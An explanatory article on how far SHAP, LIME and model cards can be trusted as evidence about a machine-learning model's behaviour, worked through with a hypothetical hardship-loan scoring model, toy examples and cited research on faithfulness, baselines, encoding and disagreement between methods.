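# Whether Post-hoc Explanations and Model Cards Give Reliable Evidence about Model Behaviour

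## Explanations, model cards and what counts as evidence

Post-hoc explanations and model cards provide information about a machine-learning model without providing the model itself. A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output using a separate procedure that does not change the model. A model card is a structured document in which a developer states a model's intended use, test results and limits. Organisations that buy, audit or regulate AI systems often have to judge how a model behaves from one or both of these and little else.

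### Models, and ways of getting at them

A model here is a function that turns inputs, called features, into an output. A feature might be an applicant's income or a word in a text. Developers choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs fit the recorded outcomes of past cases.

Some trained models are short enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that predicts whether a person will be arrested again after release. It consists of three rules about age and number of past crimes, and anyone who has the rules can work out its output by hand. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for the same purpose, relies on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin reports that the two are equally accurate. She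 calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it proprietary, and many models are both.

Post-hoc explanation exists for the black boxes. The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put it; for a deep network, or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees, a simpler explanation model has to stand in. That stand-in must differ from the original somewhere. If it matched completely, Rudin points out, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original any more. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, while Lundberg and Lee set out to build better approximations. (Readability also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the case of attention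 mechanisms, the parts of a language network that weight some words above others. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the network's reasoning.)

Outsiders who cannot inspect a model's internals may still have query access, which means they can send the model inputs they choose and see its outputs, as most people do with ChatGPT. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least query access because they can definitively attribute the evidence it produces to the system under audit. Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices.

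In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add that a model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the findings depend on which queries the auditor thinks of. They want auditors to have white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. A model card counts as outside-the-box information, though they rate it as less informative than full records of training and testing.

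### Where the tools came from

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) came first. It varies an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) were concerned that people were judging models by their accuracy on held-out data, which can be badly misleading. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

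A year later Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce an attribution, a list of numbers, one per feature, that add up to the model's output or approximate it. SHAP calculates its numbers with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards to address a different problem. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, they observed that systematic errors in commercial models were coming to light only after release, when the people affected complained. Their example is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. They proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one-to-two-page record with its test results broken down by group, and they wanted policymakers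 and affected people, as well as engineers, to read it. The paper was published at a conference in January 2019.

All three are now routine. SHAP is often the first technique practitioners try on a black box, according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes its reputation as the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes how legal researchers use SHAP and LIME on court judgments. Model cards spread as developers shared models online, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

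### A model for hardship loans

Suppose a city runs a fund that makes small loans to households in difficulty, and buys a scoring model from a vendor. (Buying is common. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports that 75% of the firms surveyed already used AI, and that a third of the uses came from third parties.) The model uses an applicant's income, debts, missed payments, months at the current address and other features to estimate the chance of repayment as a score between 0 and 1. The fund lends at 0.50 and above. The vendor will not share the model, an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, but it supplies a model card and a SHAP chart for any application the city asks about.

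One applicant scores 0.38, and the fund refuses the loan. The chart for this case starts from 0.60, the average score of past applicants. This average is the baseline, the reference with which an explanation compares a case. The chart then lists −0.15 for missed payments, −0.12 for income, +0.05 for months at the current address and zero for everything else, which brings the total to 0.38. The model card lists consumer lending as the intended use, reports 84% accuracy on the vendor's test data, and states that accuracy was similar for men and women.

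The city wants to know why the fund refused this applicant, and probably also what would have changed the result. It wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, for instance whether a man and a woman with the same finances get the same score. And it wants to know how the model will behave in use with the city's own applicants, who are poorer than the people in the vendor's test data.

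This is partly a question about counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the model would output if a stated part of the input were different. Even the refusal alone can be explained in several ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank with a similar tree ensemble that owes its customers a reason. The bank could name the feature that a local approximation ranks highest, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or have a loan officer write an explanation afterwards, and these reasons may not agree.

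### When a report is evidence

A chart, a card or a test result supports a claim only if that result would be less likely were the claim false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the condition in symbols. Evidence E supports hypothesis H if and only if

P(E given H) > P(E given not-H).

The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, a common measure of how strongly the evidence supports H. Multiplying the odds on H before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

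Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 100 scoring models on the market. Seventy are even-handed, meaning they treat men and women with the same finances alike, and 30 are biased, meaning they do not. Before it sees any report, the city should put the chance that its own model is even-handed at 70%. The vendor then sends a favourable chart, which shows no weight on sex or any obvious stand-in for it. How much the city should change its estimate depends on how often biased models come with such a chart too.

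| What the city receives | Even-handed models with this result | Biased models with this result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable chart, equally common for both | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 1 | 63/90 = 70% |
| Favourable chart, somewhat rarer for biased models | 63 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 1.5 | 63/81 = 78% |
| A pass on a test that most biased models fail | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 4.5 | 63/69 = 91% |

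In the top row, the chart should not change the city's view, even if it was computed correctly and supplied honestly. These numbers are invented, and which row a real chart belongs in is an empirical question. The answer can differ from claim to claim. A chart that is worthless as evidence about bias might be good evidence that missed payments lowered this applicant's score.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's output. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the husky map will probably take it as a sign that the network has recognised a dog. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label.

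*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, rejects likelihood ratios as an account of evidence and notes that their defenders generally limit the account to simple statistical hypotheses. Cen and Alur instead use the classical hypothesis test. The audit starts from a presumption, such as that the model complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor's choice of threshold determines how often the audit errs in each direction. On both accounts, a test that good and bad models pass equally often is useless for telling them apart, so the disagreement matters less here than it might seem.

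### Four things a report might match

It should also be clear what an explanation is supposed to be accurate about. "The chart is accurate" could mean that the chart matches one output, the model's behaviour over many inputs, the deployed system, or the world described by the training data.

The single output in this example is 0.38. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in one prediction from trust in a model, and warned that features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and that features that matter overall may not matter near that input. Missed payments could be the main reason for this refusal but hardly affect the output for most other applicants.

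When an explanation makes a claim about a model over many inputs, it is easy to confuse matching the model's outputs with matching its computation. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not take race as an input. Because both features correlate with race, a surrogate (a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one) could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, which would be wrong about what the black box uses to make them.

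Even a good explanation of a model leaves out the rest of the deployed system, including the clerk who types in the application and the officer who can overrule the score. COMPAS does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors, so if staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, over half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake.

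Whether missed payments make people less likely to repay, or only accompany something that does, is a question about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no explanation can settle such a question on its own, because it describes the model and never takes the structure of the world as an input. They retell a 2021 study of networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed the networks relying partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right. The researchers confirmed this by exchanging the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images, which shifted the networks' outputs much more than exchanging equally large patches chosen at random. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came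 from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Nothing in the maps showed that the lungs were valid grounds for a diagnosis and the markers were not. To judge that, someone had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two, and an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much they can differ.

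"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with a classifier deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and 10 of the 27 trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, the number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Snow is an implausible reason to call an animal a wolf, but the explanation was useful because it was faithful to the classifier. If another tool had highlighted the ears and muzzle, its explanation would have been more plausible but false, and the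 students would have had less reason to doubt the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on an explanation of a re-offending score. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If the fund's loan officers find −0.15 for missed payments sensible, that shows only that the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and think the practical question is how faithful a method is for a given model and range of inputs. Researchers have no settled way to measure this, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that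 the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

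## What a SHAP value measures

The −0.15 for missed payments in the loan fund's chart is a Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley published the game-theory rule behind it in 1953, and researchers used the rule to explain single predictions before SHAP existed, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Here the players are the model's features, and the meaning of the −0.15 depends on how the game is defined.

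### From a game to a prediction

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that any group S of them would earn without the rest. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. The second bracket is the amount that i adds by joining S. In the first bracket, |S| is the number of players in S, and n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is the number of orders in which n players can arrive. The whole bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the amount that player i adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders.

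In SHAP the players are features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S are fixed at their values in the case being explained and the others vary. In the fund's chart, v(S) is 0.60, the average output, when no feature is fixed, and 0.38, the applicant's score, when every feature is fixed. Fixing the missed payments first might lower the expected score from 0.60 to 0.50, and fixing them after income might lower it by more. The −0.15 for missed payments is the average of these changes over all the orders in which the features can be fixed.

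The Shapley value is the only way to divide a payoff among players that has all four of the following properties. The values add up to the payoff of the full group (efficiency). In SHAP, this payoff is the model's output minus its average output, which is −0.22 for the refused applicant. Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value (symmetry). A player who adds nothing to any group gets zero (the dummy property). If one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in that game is the sum of their values in the other two (additivity).

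Shapley proved that no other formula has all four. His proof builds any game by adding up simple games, each of which is worth a fixed amount if every member of some group is present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group add nothing, so they get nothing, and the members are interchangeable, so they split the amount equally. Additivity then determines each player's share in the original game. Lundberg and Lee arrived at the same formula from slightly different requirements. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group as before. Both proofs take the value function as given, and most of the problems with SHAP come from the choice of that function.

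### A feature that decides the output and scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns 3/2 if x2 = 1 and −1/2 if x2 = 0. All four inputs are equally likely. The case to explain is the input (1,1), where the output is 1.

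| Features fixed | Inputs that remain possible | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4 |
| x1 = 1 | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | (0,1) and (1,1) | (3/2 + 1) / 2 = 5/4 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 |

Two features can be added in two orders, and each order has weight 1/2. Adding x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a step of +1/4, while adding it after x2 lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, a step of −1/4. The score for x1 is the average of these steps, 0. For x2, the steps are +1/2 (from 3/4 to 5/4) when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its score is 1/4. The two scores add up to 1/4, the output minus the average output, as they should.

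Yet as long as x1 = 1, changing x2 has no effect on the output, and the only way to get a different output is to change x1. Ranking the features' importance by these scores would therefore put them in the wrong order. The calculation is exact, so sampling error cannot explain this.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a general version in which the model returns 1 + 2α at (0,1) and 1 − 6α at (0,0), for any α other than zero. The example above has α = 1/4. At (1,1) the score of x1 is always 0 and the score of x2 is always α, so with α = 10 the irrelevant feature, x2, would score 10. They attribute this to the averaging. The expected values include outputs at x1 = 0, which do not matter to this prediction, and a suitable choice of those outputs can produce almost any score. The researchers have also constructed continuous models with the same defect, so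 the problem is not confined to toy models with 0-or-1 inputs, but it is still unclear how often a model trained on real data behaves this way.

### What the zero means, and how people read it

SHAP can be defended on the grounds that it divides up the difference between an output and the average output, and is not meant to identify what would change the output. On this reading, x1's score of zero is correct. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output if nothing else is known, but lowers it by the same amount if x2 = 1 is already known, and the two effects cancel. The score of x2 is also consistent with the dummy property, because the model uses x2 whenever x1 = 0. For other inputs, x1 does receive a nonzero score, +1/2 at (1,0) and −1/2 at (0,0). Sarpong and Commey defend attributions in general along these lines, arguing that two methods can disagree without either being wrong because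 they make different comparisons.

This seems mathematically correct. But it helps a refused applicant only if people who look at SHAP charts read them as dividing up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and the evidence indicates that most do not.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed people explanations of a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Of the 316 participants, 54 got only a SHAP chart and a short note on what it conveyed. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the chart, such as which two features had the biggest impact. Other questions asked for information the chart didn't contain, such as whether a higher value of some feature would raise or lower the score. On those, the same participants chose the correct option, "cannot tell from this explanation", only 28.7%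 of the time.

In interviews, nine other people all read the sizes and signs correctly, but four also mistook them for a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". A separate group used a chatbot that pointed out such mistakes and supplied a more suitable explanation. This group recognised the chart's limits more often, but still in only 65.7% of answers.

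Most of these participants knew little about AI. An earlier experiment with 200 people, by Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, suggests that clearer charts will not fix the problem. The explanations came from simple, transparent models, so unfaithful approximation could not have caused the errors. Feature-importance explanations were among the easiest to understand and the most prone to over-reading, and people who over-read them tended to be overconfident. Professionals make similar errors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but used it anyway to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, found SHAP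 significantly harder to understand for cases near a model's decision boundary, where a small change could reverse the decision and an applicant has most reason to ask for an explanation.

### Corrected scores and what they cost

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the misleading zero to the value function, so they replace that function and keep Shapley's formula. They set v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output (or, for a numerical output, keeps it within a chosen tolerance) and v(S) = 0 otherwise. They model this on voting power, where a voter matters to the extent that joining a coalition turns it from losing to winning.

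In the two-feature example, fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1, whether or not x2 is also fixed. Fixing x2 alone, or neither feature, does not. Fixing x1 therefore adds 1 and fixing x2 adds 0, in either order, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output.

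These scores lack some of the information that made SHAP attractive. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they cannot show that missed payments lowered an applicant's score while a stable address raised it, or by how many points.

These scores are also hard to compute. No known algorithm calculates them exactly in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that stays manageable as the number of features grows. For complex models, even checking whether one set of features guarantees the output is too hard. The three researchers' tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores from randomly chosen orders and checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. With these shortcuts, nuSHAP took under five seconds on average on ten sets of tabular data, and 49 seconds on images of handwritten digits, where SHAP took 281. But a guarantee that holds over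 a sample may not hold for the model's other inputs. For example, if nobody else in the sample has the applicant's income and debts, those two features will appear to guarantee the refusal because the sample contains no counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared how SHAP and nuSHAP rank the top five features, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a dataset with four features to 0.00 on the digit images, and they conclude that there is "essentially no correlation". That seems too strong given the 0.84, although high agreement is easier to reach with only four features to rank. The low agreement elsewhere shows that two reasonable definitions of "most important feature" can pick out very different features. It does not by itself show that SHAP is wrong, because the two tools measure different things.

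### The choices behind one chart

Even someone who accepts SHAP's general approach has to make several decisions before producing a chart, and the chart rarely records them.

One is the baseline. Instead of averaging over many inputs, the calculation can fill in the missing features from a single reference input. For the two-feature model and the input (1,1), each possible reference gives these scores:

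| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last row is the original answer. Its zero for x1 is the average of +1/2, −1/2 and two zeros, and x2's whole score comes from the comparison with (0,0).

The choice of comparison group can change whether a feature counts for or against an applicant. Suppose each extra $1,000 of annual income adds 0.01 to the fund's score, whatever the other features are. The applicant earns $18,000 and the vendor's past applicants earn $30,000 on average, so income contributes (18 − 30) × 0.01 = −0.12, as in the chart. If the comparison group is instead the city's own applicants, who earn $15,000 on average, income contributes +0.03 in the same model. Both values are correct because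 each compares the applicant with a different group.

The analyst must also decide how to fill in the features that are not fixed. Marginal SHAP (also called interventional) draws their values from the reference data regardless of the fixed features. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the fixed features. The two agree when features are independent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee originally defined the game with conditional expectations, whereas KernelSHAP, their method for arbitrary models, uses marginal expectations by default.

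When features are correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP can give different scores. For example, a model might return x1 and ignore x2, on data in which x2 always equals x1 and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two scores must sum to 1/2. In marginal SHAP, fixing x2 has no effect on x1, so x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0. In conditional SHAP, fixing x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so whichever feature is fixed first receives the whole 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/4.

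In this example, conditional SHAP credits a feature that the model ignores. Marginal SHAP does not, but computing it requires running the model on inputs such as (1,0), which never occur in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes this as evaluating the model out of distribution, and a trained model may produce almost any output on inputs unlike its training data. If x2 were an applicant's sex and x1 a job title that tracked it perfectly, the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP would determine whether sex appeared on the chart.

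*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the question. Marginal values suit questions about the model, and conditional values suit questions about the process that generated the data, such as which genes matter in a patient with blood cancer. The city is asking about the vendor's model, so it probably wants marginal values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require a second model of how the features depend on each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version based on the causal structure, which the user has to know. For a linear model with two correlated features, this version matches the marginal values if a common cause explains the correlation, and the conditional values if each feature influences the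 other.

The formula needs v for every subset of features, which for 20 features means about a million subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly that number. KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results. Other methods sample orders of arrival and need four times as many samples to halve the typical error. For ensembles of decision trees, such as the fund's model, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. Its number of steps grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth, so 300 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5 take on the order of 240,000 steps. TreeSHAP has two versions, one marginal and one that approximates conditional values from the training data. The values are exact only for the version chosen, and the two versions disagree when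 features are correlated.

### How encoding changes the chart

A less obvious choice is how to represent each feature, such as whether to enter age in years or in bands, or whether to merge small ethnic categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how such routine decisions affect SHAP. Their main example is a tree-based model that uses US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age had a weight of 0.99 and ranked first among the features. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 equally wide bands, gave everyone the median age of their band, and ran SHAP again on the same model. For that person, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth.

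The researchers then played a vendor who wants to hide the use of age from an auditor. The vendor leaves the model alone and searches for the age bands that push age furthest down the ranking. The SHAP values still had to add up to the same yes-or-no prediction about as often as with ordinary bands. They matched the prediction in at least 88% of cases, and in at least 98% when the researchers merged racial categories instead. On a second task, predicting who has public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero.

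Agreement on yes or no is a weak check because very different attributions can pass it. Although the model stayed fixed, the explainer used altered ages, so strictly speaking it explained the output for a slightly different person. An auditor with the raw data could discover this, but in the scenario the auditor receives only data the vendor has already processed.

In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model with each new encoding, and age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking. (The data have eight features, but the encoding splits categories into many columns.) This larger change is weaker evidence against SHAP, because a model trained on age bands may really use age differently, whereas retraining cannot explain the fall from first to fifth.

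Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and cite an impossibility theorem that none can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a chart. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor for the same information, starting with the reference data, the treatment of missing features and the encoding.

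### Where SHAP values are exact and informative

SHAP values are much easier to interpret when a model's output is a sum of separate effects, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, with one function per feature. Each feature then contributes the same amount whatever order the features are added in, so averaging over orders changes nothing. Its marginal SHAP value is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the reference data. With charts for enough different applicants, a reader could reconstruct each function up to an additive constant.

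For a linear model, SHAP values also show how the output would change if a feature moved to its reference average, which people wrongly assume SHAP charts show for any model. If income has the steady effect assumed above, earning the reference average of $30,000 would raise the applicant's score by exactly 0.12, from 0.38 to 0.50, enough for the loan. This inference requires knowing that the model is linear in income, which the chart does not show. Linear regression adds up effects in this way, as does an ensemble of trees that each split only once. Logistic regression does so on the log-odds scale, but not in the probabilities it reports. Deeper trees, like most models that need explaining, allow one feature's effect to depend on another.

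In the two-feature example, fixing x1 alone raises the expected output by 1/4 and fixing x2 alone raises it by 1/2, but fixing both raises it by only 1/4. The interaction is the shortfall of 1/2 from the sum of the separate effects. SHAP subtracts half of this shortfall from each feature's score, which here leaves x1 with a score of zero. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies* describes a diagnostic called Shapley residuals, which for marginal SHAP measures how much interaction the scores leave out. A vendor could report it alongside a SHAP chart.

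Interactions also make a zero SHAP value weaker evidence than a non-zero one. If a model does not use a feature, the feature's exact marginal SHAP value is zero for every applicant. A single non-zero value for sex would therefore prove that the fund's model uses sex. A zero would not prove that the model ignores sex, since x1 had a value of zero even though it alone determined the output. The city would learn more from the values for several hundred applicants than from one chart, because effects that cancel for one person often do not cancel for another.

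## What a LIME explanation measures, and why methods disagree

The vendor could also have explained the refused loan with LIME. The chart would look much like the SHAP chart, with one signed number per feature, but each number would be a coefficient in a surrogate model that approximates the original model near a single input, rather than a share of the difference between an output and a baseline.

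### How LIME fits its surrogate

LIME needs only query access to the classifier. It first represents the input in a form a person can read, which for a newsgroup post is a list of its words. It then makes copies of the post with words deleted at random and records the classifier's output for each copy. It fits a linear model to these outputs using only a few of the words, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and reports the model's coefficients. If "Posting" has a coefficient of +0.2 for the class "atheist", its presence raises the linear model's estimate of the probability of "atheist" by 0.2.

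In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, slightly simplified, the explanation of an input x is the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the model's output for a copy, and g(z′) is the surrogate's output for the same copy, written as a row of ones and zeros (word kept or word deleted). The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and x, so a larger σ lets more distant copies count. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others, which makes it a cap on length. Searching every possible set of K words would take too long, so LIME picks K words with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those K by least squares.

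Changing the weights alone can change the explanation. KernelSHAP's regression doesn't limit the number of features in the explanation, and it gives the most weight to copies of the input that keep almost all or almost none of its features. Sarpong and Commey point out that these weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values, while LIME's usual weights do not give coefficients with Shapley's properties. The explanation also depends on the readable description of the input. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no set of patches could explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

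### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME explains a model near one input, and the user decides how near. A model with a single feature z and the output f(z) = z³ − z shows what can go wrong. The input to explain is z = 0, and the surrogate is a line fitted to three points, −h, 0 and h, where h sets the width of the neighbourhood. The outputs at these points are −(h³ − h), 0 and h³ − h. The least-squares slope is the sum of z × f(z) divided by the sum of z², which is 2h(h³ − h) / 2h², or h² − 1.

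| Width h | Slope from three points | Slope from many evenly spread points | Variation in output that the many-point line captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.85 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 70% |
| 2 | +3 | +1.40 | 64% |

So the same feature of the same input can lower the output, have no effect or raise it. Each three-point slope is correct for its own range. Moving z from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6. An applicant would need the explanation whose range matches how much they could change the feature.

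Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. This helps only if the copies cover the range. With three points, the outputs always lie on a straight line, so the surrogate fits perfectly at every width and the figure would not reveal the problem. With many evenly spread points, the slope is 3h²/5 − 1, which still changes sign as h grows, but the poorer fit at widths 1 and 2 is a sign that no straight line describes the model well there.

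### Variation between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs with the same settings can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, describe it as sensitive to that noise. Both could be right, since the effect depends on the number of copies and on how close the coefficient is to zero.

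In the cubic example, the many-point slope is almost exactly zero at h = 1.29. A run with 100 random points would typically miss it by about 0.05, so roughly half of all runs would give a positive effect and half a negative one. With 5,000 points the typical error falls below 0.01, but the sign is still about equally likely to be positive or negative. The cap on length also makes explanations less stable. If K is 5 and the fifth and sixth strongest features are nearly tied, a feature can appear in one run and be missing from the next.

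Using more copies or averaging several runs reduces the noise but takes more time. In 2016, 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. The result would still depend on the choice of neighbourhood. With a million points, it would be very close to +1.40 at h = 2 and −0.85 at h = 0.5.

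### What a better average fit gives up

LIME's surrogate can fail to reproduce the model's output even for the input it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested neural networks trained on 16 datasets, explaining ten predictions from each with 5,000 perturbed copies of the input and five features. The surrogate's output differed from the model's in all 160 cases. With outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was above 1.0, more than half the distance between the two classes.

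LIME misses because it minimises the average error over all the copies, and the original input has no special status among them. Koriche and colleagues compared it with surrogates that must match the model exactly at the explained input. LIME sometimes had the lower average error, for example 0.190 against 0.224 on one dataset, but its advantage tended to be larger where it missed by more (a correlation of 0.92). In 56 of the 160 cases it had no advantage. LIME therefore achieved its better average fit by being less accurate on the prediction the user had asked about.

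They also compared the model's output for the explained input with its outputs for other inputs that the surrogate scores the same. These outputs were closer when the surrogate had to match the model exactly at the explained input. Their method was designed to improve this measure, and their classifiers returned only −1 or 1, a jump that a linear surrogate fits badly, so the gaps may be smaller for models that return probabilities. An exact match does not solve the problem of width either, since every line in the cubic example passes through the correct output at z = 0, but a buyer can easily check whether the surrogate and the model match. If the model gave the refused applicant 0.38 and LIME's surrogate gives 0.55, the surrogate's score would have meant approval.

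### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They used "disagreement" to mean different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs.

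The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. Gradient methods measure how steeply a model's output changes as a feature changes slightly. Some multiply that slope by the feature's value, or average it along a path from a baseline. For a neural network trained on only seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on text, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of a news item's top 11 words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP did agree closely on images (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order). The researchers used enough samples for the results to settle, so noise between runs explains little of the disagreement.

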